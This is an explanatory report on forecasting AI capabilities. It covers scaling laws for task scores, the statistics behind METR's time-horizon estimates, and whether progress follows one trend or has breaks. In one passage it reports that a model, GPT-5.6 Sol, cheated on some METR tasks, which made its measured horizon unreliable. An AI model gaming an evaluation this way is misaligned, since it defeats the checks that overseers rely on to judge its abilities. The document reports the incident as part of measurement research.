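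Only the S-shaped group looks like emergence, so 61% is not the share of tasks that have jumps. Forecasts need a wider error band for noisy scores and a different curve for scores that rise and then fall. A task may also show no trend because the models tested were too similar. Lourie and colleagues give the example of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which showed a trend across the wide range of losses in Gadre's study but not in a second study, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range.

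Other differences between the two studies are harder to dismiss. On the CommonsenseQA test, scores rose and fell as scale increased in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second. Both studies used models trained on some of the same text, but they differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer choices. Even the text used to measure the loss can matter. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

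Lourie and colleagues used existing data from only two projects and accept that better methods may eventually overcome these difficulties. Other studies suggest that task performance can be more predictable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which task accuracy often followed simple power laws in training compute under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that training loss tracks capability across changes in model size, architecture and even tokenisation, as long as the training data stay the same.

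That condition explains only part of the disagreement. Task scores can be fairly predictable within one laboratory's controlled series of models, whereas Lourie and colleagues found that models trained on different text can follow different trends. But most of their 46 tasks were irregular even with the training and validation data held fixed. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. Public forecasts usually compare models from different developers and years, which makes scores harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling* notes that training a model after the main run to follow instructions or match human preferences can also shift its scores considerably, without any change in the main run's compute. On a plot of scores against that compute, the shift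 looks like an unexplained jump.

Another response is to stop assuming a particular formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple family of curves fits all the patterns in task scores, and trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic scaling law. Both errors are small, which is some evidence that task scores are not hopelessly unpredictable.

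But an average error is a poor measure of the risk of surprise. An average of two points could mean an error of about two points on every task, or perfect predictions on 60 of the 66 tasks and errors of 22 points on the other six. Anyone using such a method to anticipate new capabilities would need to know the largest errors as well as the average, especially on difficult tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* observes that earlier scaling-law methods had not been tested on reasoning benchmarks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

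## Measuring one model: METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model is expected to complete 50% of the time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes horizons for many leading models, and forecasters fit trends to them much as they would to direct measurements. But each horizon is an estimate from a fitted curve, which has its own assumptions about tails. An error in one model's horizon appears as a residual from the trend, which a forecaster could mistake for a jump in capability.

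### From passes and failures to a number of hours

Since January 2026, METR has tested models on *Time Horizon 1.1*, a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable times, it generally relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of tasks without usable times at 29%. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

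The AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR assumes that the probability of success depends on the task's length t through a logistic curve:

p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

The margin of ability over difficulty is β(ln h − ln t), so difficulty here means the logarithm of task length. At t = h the margin is zero and the model succeeds half the time, which makes h the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

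horizon at p = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These estimates imply a β of about 0.6, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.5.

To find h and β, METR maximises the weighted log-likelihood

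Σ w·[S·ln p + (1 − S)·ln(1 − p)],

where the sum runs over tasks, p is the curve's prediction for a task and S is the share of attempts that succeeded. The weight w is 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in the same family. Families are groups of similar tasks, and the suite has about 80 of them, with between 1 and 20 tasks each. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR fits every AI model separately, and one model's results have no effect on another's curve.

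The error band comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task, before each refit. Resampling only the attempts would make the band far too narrow, because attempts at the same task usually have the same result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that all attempts agreed for 83% of model-task pairs. The fitted curves would predict about 60% if attempts were independent.

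For models in the middle of the range, the resulting interval is roughly symmetric on a log scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes with an interval of 32 to 106, slightly less than a factor of two either way. For Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which extends a factor of 2.3 below the estimate and 5.5 above it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite was nearly saturated. A resample can easily leave out most of the few long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, and the fitted curve can then extend far to the right. The long upper tail therefore reflects a shortage of hard tasks and is not evidence that capability itself is heavy-tailed. Even so, a symmetric Gaussian error on the log scale would describe the uncertainty in this estimate badly.

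### Failures on easy tasks

Because the logistic curve has a thin tail, a model with a long horizon and a reasonably steep curve should almost never fail a task of a minute or two, but models occasionally do. Alexander Barry examined the consequences in a March 2026 research note for METR.

Such lapses have a large effect on a maximum-likelihood fit. If a model passes nine out of ten attempts at easy tasks, that result is about 17 times as probable under a curve that predicts 98% success as under one that predicts 99.9%. The fit therefore lowers predicted success on easy tasks, which flattens the whole curve because it has only one slope. A flatter curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length than a steeper one and, for a model that passes most of the suite, falls to 50% at a longer one.

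Barry tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially. Opus 4.6 was the closest to the upper end of the suite, where there are few long tasks to constrain the right side of the curve.

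The effect is much larger at high success rates. The horizons before and after the change imply that β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.95. With those slopes, the length of task Opus 4.6 could complete 99% of the time rises from about 20 seconds to about 4 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more very short tasks to measure one accurately, and a few broken tasks or a different method could change the result considerably.

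Until March 2026, METR's fitting code included a penalty on steep slopes, which made the curves too flat. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

### Testing curves with thicker tails

If models fail easy tasks more often than the logistic curve predicts, a curve with a thicker tail might fit better. Barry tried eleven alternatives in a note for METR. One of them, the reliability ceiling, multiplies the logistic probability by 0.995, so the predicted failure rate is at least 1 in 200 even on trivial tasks. Barry based this figure loosely on research into human error. Another uses the heavy-tailed Cauchy curve, 1/2 + arctan(x)/π, where x is the margin. A third uses the Weibull curve from survival analysis and treats failure at a task like a death.

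Other versions kept the logistic curve but gave all AI models the same slope, or minimised squared error, which reduces the influence of predictions near 0 or 100%. Four non-parametric methods, such as a rolling average, fitted the data without assuming a formula for the curve.

For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of about 2. For recent models, most alternative methods lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and raised the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. These changes are large for anyone who needs an exact figure, but they generally stay within the bootstrap intervals.

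Barry then compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the missing results. The logistic curve with a common slope did best, on both squared error and log-likelihood. The ordinary logistic, the reliability ceiling, the Weibull and one of the non-parametric methods came next, with about equal results, and the Cauchy curve was not among them. So the lapses on easy tasks are real, but the curve with the thickest tail did not represent them best. One possible reason is that the Cauchy curve is symmetric, so it can allow for surprising failures on easy tasks only by also predicting surprising successes on very hard ones.

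The common-slope model keeps the thin tail but estimates the slope from all the models together, so a few lapses by one of them can hardly flatten its curve. Under this model, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 8 hours 20 minutes, and every model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

This comparison cannot show which curve is right at very high reliability. On the logistic curve, a model succeeds 99.9% of the time if the task is short enough, whereas the curve with the reliability ceiling never reaches that rate, however short the task. But for the same h and β, the two curves never differ by more than half a percentage point, and 228 tasks are too few to detect such a small difference.

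The choice of tasks can matter even more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at one of these tasks, which its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised information about the RE-Bench tasks. Barry suspects the result just shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

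Earlier revisions to the suite had comparable effects. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its horizon estimate for an unchanged GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, also unchanged, fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the previous interval of 4.0 to 16.1.

### Errors in the human times

All these fits treat the length of each task as known exactly. Barry's note for METR estimated the error in these lengths by comparing different people's times on the same task, and experts' estimates with measured times. The analysis assumed lognormal errors. About 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor for a measured task to about 1.65.

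Barry checked the lognormal assumption against the data and found that it fit reasonably well, with no clear difference in spread across tasks. A thin tail on the log scale seems justified, at least in this case.

Even well-behaved noise can bias the horizon. The longest recorded task lengths are likely to be overestimates, because tasks can rank as longest partly through error. A model that passes those tasks gets credit for too many hours. Noise in task lengths also flattens the fitted curve, which tends to lower the 80% horizon. When Barry capped all lengths at 8 hours, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, and some stayed above 8 hours. Gross overestimates of a few long tasks therefore cannot explain the high figures.

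Barry's other correction, called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it. For each of several values of λ, Barry created 200 data sets in which the task lengths had extra noise, with λ times the estimated variance of the existing noise. Refitting the horizon to each data set showed how it changed with λ, and Barry summarised the relationship as

horizon(λ)/horizon(0) = e^(cλ),

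where c is a fitted constant. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate for data with no noise at all. For Opus 4.6, the correction had different effects on different curves.

| Curve | 50% horizon before (approx.) | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon before (approx.) | 80% horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11 h 15 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
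| Logistic with common slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |

The correction narrows the spread of the 50% horizons from more than three and a half hours to about an hour. Much of the disagreement between curves may therefore come from differences in their sensitivity to the same noise, and the common slope appears to be the least sensitive.

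The correction is very uncertain. Nobody can simulate negative noise, so the last step depends entirely on the exponential formula holding outside the simulated range. When Barry added as much noise as the data were already thought to contain, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon rose by anywhere from zero to 150%, so the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon.

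A later analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), suggests that errors shared by many tasks matter more than independent ones. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and averaging over more tasks would not reduce such an error.

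The same analysis found a bias opposite to Barry's. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who ran into difficulty and gave up. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. Since the noise correction lowers them by a similar amount for the strongest models, it is unclear whether the published figures are too high or too low overall. A bias that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would not change the growth rate, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

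### Equal multiples of time, unequal gains in ability

METR's curve also assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Every tenfold increase in length then adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's 228 tasks by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t).

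Each AI model has its own ability α, while all the models share β and f. The function f is a non-decreasing spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces. A fuller version lets each task's difficulty differ from f(log₂ t) by two Gaussian terms, one for the task's family and one for the task itself. In that version, the results of repeated attempts at the same task can also be correlated.

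The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so tasks of 3 minutes and 25 minutes are about equally hard for AI on average. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian compared both versions of their fit with a common-slope logistic on task families left out of the fitting, and both did better on all twelve measures of predictive accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 period, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's original intervals. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly match the logistic, so the reanalysis barely changes recent horizons.

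The fuller version represents failures on short tasks without a heavy tail. It combines a logistic curve with Gaussian variation in difficulty, so a model can fail a two-minute task because that task is unusually hard for AI. The high agreement among repeated attempts at the same task supports this explanation, since random lapses would more often produce a mix of passes and failures. If it is right, forecasters need to know which short tasks are hard as well as how often a model lapses.

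The flat stretch could also make steady progress look like a jump on a chart of horizons, because where f is flat, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon. METR's published chart largely avoids this because its method assumes a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of α, once rescaled, match METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own horizon estimates do. METR's chart therefore seems to track an underlying ability well, but its labels in minutes are less reliable in the flat stretch.

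### Models beyond the longest tasks

By May 2026 the strongest models had reached the limit of what the task suite could measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Refitting the same results could not solve this problem, because estimating where success falls to 50% requires failures on long tasks.

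METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to its full title, these abilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is longer than any task in the previous suite.

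The update also tests judgment. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Earlier horizons were measured on tasks that a program could check against clear criteria, so a long horizon on such tasks is weak evidence about work that depends on judgment.

Longer tasks should provide more failures for fitting the curve, which would reduce the problem that made the interval for Opus 4.6 so wide. But they also make errors in human times more important, because the lengths of very long tasks are more often estimates. If these estimates are as noisy as the older ones, a task estimated at 40 hours has an 80% range of roughly 10 to 150 hours. Adding tasks would average out independent errors, but it would not correct a tendency to overestimate or underestimate task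 lengths in general.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that f, the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of time, may not stay a straight line and could become flat or steep again beyond the range they studied. If it flattened beyond a day, going from a one-day to a one-week horizon would take much less extra ability than the same proportional increase did at shorter lengths. Checks based on a straight-line fit would not detect the change, so METR would need to estimate f again with the longer tasks included.

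## Extrapolating progress: one trend or several

Forecasters usually plot a capability figure for each model against its release date and extend a straight line through the points:

y = a + b·t + ε,

where t is the release date, b is growth per year and ε is the residual. They treat the residuals as Gaussian, independent of one another and equally large for every model. When y is the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a straight line means exponential growth. The other common choice for y is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a regularly updated version of the single scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI set the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

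The standard error of a forecast for date t is

σ·√(1 + 1/n + (t − m)²/S),

where σ is the typical size of a residual, n is the number of models, m is their mean release date and S is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from m. With twelve models spread evenly over three years, the error two years after the last model is only about 1.5σ. The band widens slowly because the formula allows for error in estimating the slope but not for a change in the slope.

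The residuals don't fit the assumptions very well. Epoch AI's interval is 115 to 133 points for GPT-4 (March 2023) but only 149 to 152 for GPT-5.1 (November 2025). METR's intervals, by contrast, are widest for some of the newest models. Many analysts also keep only models that set a record, and a model is more likely to set one if error happens to raise its score.

The release date stands in for the things that drive progress, such as computing power, data and better training methods. Forecasters can't easily use computing power instead. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record for 62 selected models and found both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute for only seven.

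Still, a straight line has fit past progress well. METR's method does not use release dates to estimate horizons, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential growth is an empirical finding. METR's original line had an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But a high R² is weak evidence against a trend break. Suppose horizons double every seven months for five years and then every four months for a year and a half, with no noise. A single straight line through models spread evenly over that period still has an R² of 0.99.

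### The speed-up of 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterward. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found the same break on its original scale, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. METR's researchers noticed a similar change in models' time horizons, whose doubling time seemed to fall from about seven months to about four. Epoch AI estimates a smaller acceleration in these horizons, of 40% in October 2024, which would reduce a doubling time of seven months to five.

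Fitting two lines instead of one always improves the fit, so the ECI paper tests how often its procedure finds a break that isn't there. The procedure fits two connected lines, chooses the date where they meet, and reports an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a true doubling within two to three months. In simulations with no change of slope, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If a forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that growth had doubled, a positive result would raise that chance only to about 40%, even if the procedure detected every real doubling. The historical break, at 1.95 times the old slope, falls just short of the paper's threshold of two.

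The break is more credible because it appears in both the ECI and METR's horizons, although the two share many models and so are not fully independent. It also has a plausible cause, since at about that time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and to release reasoning models. The first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the ECI break. That gap is only weak evidence against the explanation because the break's date is uncertain. When growth rises from 8 to 15 points a year, the new line is only 3.5 points above the old one after six months, and an error of a few points in one or two scores could hide the difference.

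The estimated speed-up depends heavily on where the fit starts. METR calculated doubling times for both versions of its task suite.

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (older models keep their original scores) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Over two years, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 13, one of 131 days by about 48, and one of 89 days by about 300. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day estimate, 107 to 161 days, implies growth of 23 to 113 times. That range excludes the forecasts from both of the other starting dates, though all three forecasts come from METR's data.

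Growth since 2024 could have become faster and still been smooth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that larger reinforcement-learning runs might bring time horizons to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two. ryan_greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and about 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps. The evidence for that period therefore supports a faster trend more than heavy-tailed gains from one release to the next.

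### Eight curves on four metrics

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests competing curves by how well they predict the performance of later models. It uses four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks.

The simplest candidate was a straight line. Another was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, which allowed for both a jump and a change in slope. A third was a line that could bend once, at a date chosen from the data. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Because the curves were fitted to the logarithm of METR's horizons, an exponential curve means that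 the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a given date, predicted those released in the following months, and measured the error. It then added one observation and repeated the process. The main test, chosen in advance, used predictions up to six months ahead.

On three of the metrics, the separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The result held when Epoch AI selected the models differently and when it corrected for more frequent releases, which can make progress look faster than it is. But several of the accelerating curves also predicted well on individual metrics, so the test gives clearer evidence that progress sped up than of how fast it is now.

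On the WeirdML V2 index, a single straight line performed best. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect anything but a large break. The other three metrics consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The 2024 acceleration may therefore be specific to such work, in which case a forecast for AI in general needs several trends.

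Nobody could have fitted the best-performing curve in early 2024, because there were no reasoning models yet. A six-month test shows which curve to extend once a new kind of model has appeared, but gives little evidence about when the next kind will appear. Epoch AI notes that the division is not perfectly clean, because models began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time.

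### Four shapes and their forecasts

The choice of curve matters far more for long forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results with a Bayesian model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty. Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and ability over time follows one of four curves: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve with a ceiling. All four score about equally well at predicting results left out of the fit.

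Their forecasts differ by years. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach one month of human work and when it would reach 125 years. The longer figure comes from the AI Futures forecasts, where it is a possible sign that AI can automate coding.

| Path of ability | One month: mean date (95% interval) | 125 years: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
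| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Each interval assumes that its own curve is right. A forecaster who gives the S-curve a 25% chance should therefore give about a 25% chance that horizons never reach 125 years, which none of the three intervals includes. Changing the required success rate has a smaller effect than changing the curve. If the model must succeed 80% of the time on a random task of that length, the three dates become one to two years later, while the dates for the straight line and the quadratic are two and a half years apart.

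Curves that nearly match over past data can diverge widely later. Suppose, as an invented example, that growth speeds up steadily from 2.2 to 3.2 doublings a year over three years. On a log scale, the closest straight line stays within about 14% of this path, well within the error of a single METR horizon estimate. If both trends continue, the accelerating path is ahead by a factor of 29 four years after the data end.

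A METR researcher objected that the accelerating curves would fit poorly if the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019. The author then extended the reanalysis to all of METR's models. The curves' scores were still close, but the older models introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The author did not try a curve with a break. The kink helps to reconcile the result with Epoch AI's, because the main reanalysis starts at about the time of the 2024 break and so tests the shape of growth since then, not whether growth accelerated. Its straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's estimate for models since 2023.

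### The plateau forecast of February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits S-curves to the same kind of data and argues that a plateau is as plausible as continued exponential growth. Its simplest model is a single S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours begins to slow, falls on 6 June 2025.

The result depends on the scale. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas this fit minimises them in the horizon itself. In this fit, a 10% error counts 1,600 times as much for a model with a 160-minute horizon as for one with a 4-minute horizon, so the last few models largely determine the curve. METR also rejects such fits because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so when data come only from that part, small changes in them can produce very different ceilings.

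This version of the plateau is testable, because an S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. In METR's original suite, the leading models nearest to June 2025 were o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, with 109, which puts the curve's ceiling at around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper's data did not include, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, though with an interval of 110 to 1,268. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in early 2026, and even the lower end of the interval that Cotra gives, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling. The newer task suite raised some recent horizons by as much as 55%, far too little to explain the difference.

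The paper's more elaborate version multiplies a component for base models by one for reasoning. The base component has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning component in June 2026. The paper also proves a result about products of such components, using the simplified form

f(x) = s(x − α)·s(x − 2α)⋯s(x − kα), with s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where x is time and α is the interval between inflection points. Before its inflection point, each component grows by a factor of about e per unit of time, and afterwards it is nearly constant. The growth rate of ln f therefore starts near k and falls by about 1 as each component levels off, until growth stops. In this model, steady exponential growth requires new technologies to arrive as fast as old ones are exhausted. A trend break like that of 2024 would mean that an unusually productive one had arrived.

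The fitted version stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025 would give a horizon of about 6 hours by July. The reasoning component could roughly double after its inflection point, which puts the plateau at around 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached that level in February, several months earlier than forecast, but the interval around its estimate is wide enough that this alone does not refute the forecast.

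Measurements from the second half of 2026 count more strongly against a plateau, but they don't form one continuous series. In June, METR could not get a reliable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from its old suite because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the estimate as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. At one doubling every four months, the range from 11 to 270 hours represents about a year and a half of progress. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported from METR's new evaluations that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. Newsroom America says some of these capabilities are still improving exponentially, with weaker results on tasks that require judgment. The forecast of a plateau in 2026 has therefore failed for work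 that a computer can check, but the paper's conditional argument that growth will stop if breakthroughs stop could still be right.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts from benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do inside companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks are messier than METR's, so a large gap is not surprising, and the horizons could still grow at the same rate. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones between June and October. Four months at one company is a short record, but if this difference in growth continues, a trend fitted to benchmarks will become steadily less useful for predicting AI's effect on research.

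### When a new version looks like faster progress

Part of an apparent trend break can come from changing the test. Costa compared the horizons of seven AI models in the original METR suite and in Time Horizon 1.1 by fitting

log₂(new horizon) = α + β·log₂(old horizon).

If β were 1, the new suite would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Costa's estimate is 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A model with twice another's horizon on the old suite therefore has about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months without any change in the models.

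The slope changed because the new suite lowered the horizons of old models such as GPT-4 and raised those of recent ones such as GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Its long-run chart uses the original scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the new scores for later models. A combined series can bend where the two versions meet even if progress is steady.

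The 2024 break appears even without the change of version. On the original suite alone, the doubling time since 2024 is 109 days, compared with 196 days over the whole period, and the ECI shows a break too. The change does affect the estimated size of the break, since the new suite shortens the recent doubling time to 89 days. Costa's test is imprecise because it uses only seven models. It has an 80% chance of detecting a distortion only if β differs from 1 by about 0.25, and it would need about 31 models to detect a difference of 0.1.

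METR's suite of November 2026 raises the same problem. Costa recommends running the same models, chosen to cover a wide range of ability, on both versions of the suite so that analysts can estimate how results on the two relate. Without that estimate, analysts cannot tell whether a faster trend on the new suite comes from the models or the tasks. Repeating the analysis on other METR data would not resolve this, because errors in the tasks affect all the models. In Costa's record, 52 of the 71 quantitative results come from the Time Horizon 1.1 programme.

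The times humans took on the tasks could also distort the slope. ErnestScribbler ran other checks, which barely changed the doubling time, but could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, their times would make the hardest tasks look too short, so the best models' measured horizons would be too low and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

### Adding the chance of another break

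Hamilton's regime-switching model assigns a probability to the next break, and an invented example shows how much this changes a forecast. Suppose the best ECI score grows by 15 points a year, and a two-year forecast has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected gain is then 30 points, and the probability of a gain above 45, five standard deviations higher, is about 3 in 10 million.

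Now suppose there is a hazard of 0.25 a year that the slope doubles to 30 points a year, and that this can happen only once. If the slope doubles after τ years, the expected gain is

15τ + 30(2 − τ) = 60 − 15τ.

This is above 45 only if τ is less than 1. The probability that the slope doubles within the first year is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%, and including the Gaussian error hardly changes it.

| Model of the next two years | Probability of gaining more than 45 points |
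|---|---|
| One trend, Gaussian error of 3 points | 3 in 10 million |
| One trend, Student-t error with three degrees of freedom and the same variance | 1 in 620 |
| One trend, slope estimated from twelve models over three years | 1 in 270 |
| Gaussian error, with a hazard of 0.25 a year that the slope doubles | 22% |

Both the heavier tail and the uncertainty about the slope raise the probability by a factor of thousands, but the possible trend break raises it far more than either. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 19 points would also give 22%, but it would imply a 6% chance that the best score so far will be lower in two years, which is impossible.

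Trends can also slow down. Suppose the slope can either halve or double, each with a hazard of 0.25 a year, and only the first change counts. The chance of gaining more than 45 points is then about 20%, and the chance of gaining less than 22.5 points is nearly the same. A wide band around the central line would not show that the high and low outcomes come from different events, which a forecaster could watch for separately.

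The weak point is the estimated hazard of 0.25 breaks a year, which rests on one break in the roughly four years covered by Epoch AI's comparison of ECI growth. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, the exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.006 to 1.4 a year. The probability of gaining more than 45 points then lies between 0.6% and 74%.

Counting another break would still leave this range wide. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found a further speed-up at Anthropic after October 2025. Two breaks in about five years would give a hazard of 0.4 a year (interval 0.05 to 1.4) and a 33% probability of a break within a year (range 5% to 75%). The 2024 break counts only once, even though it appears in several metrics.

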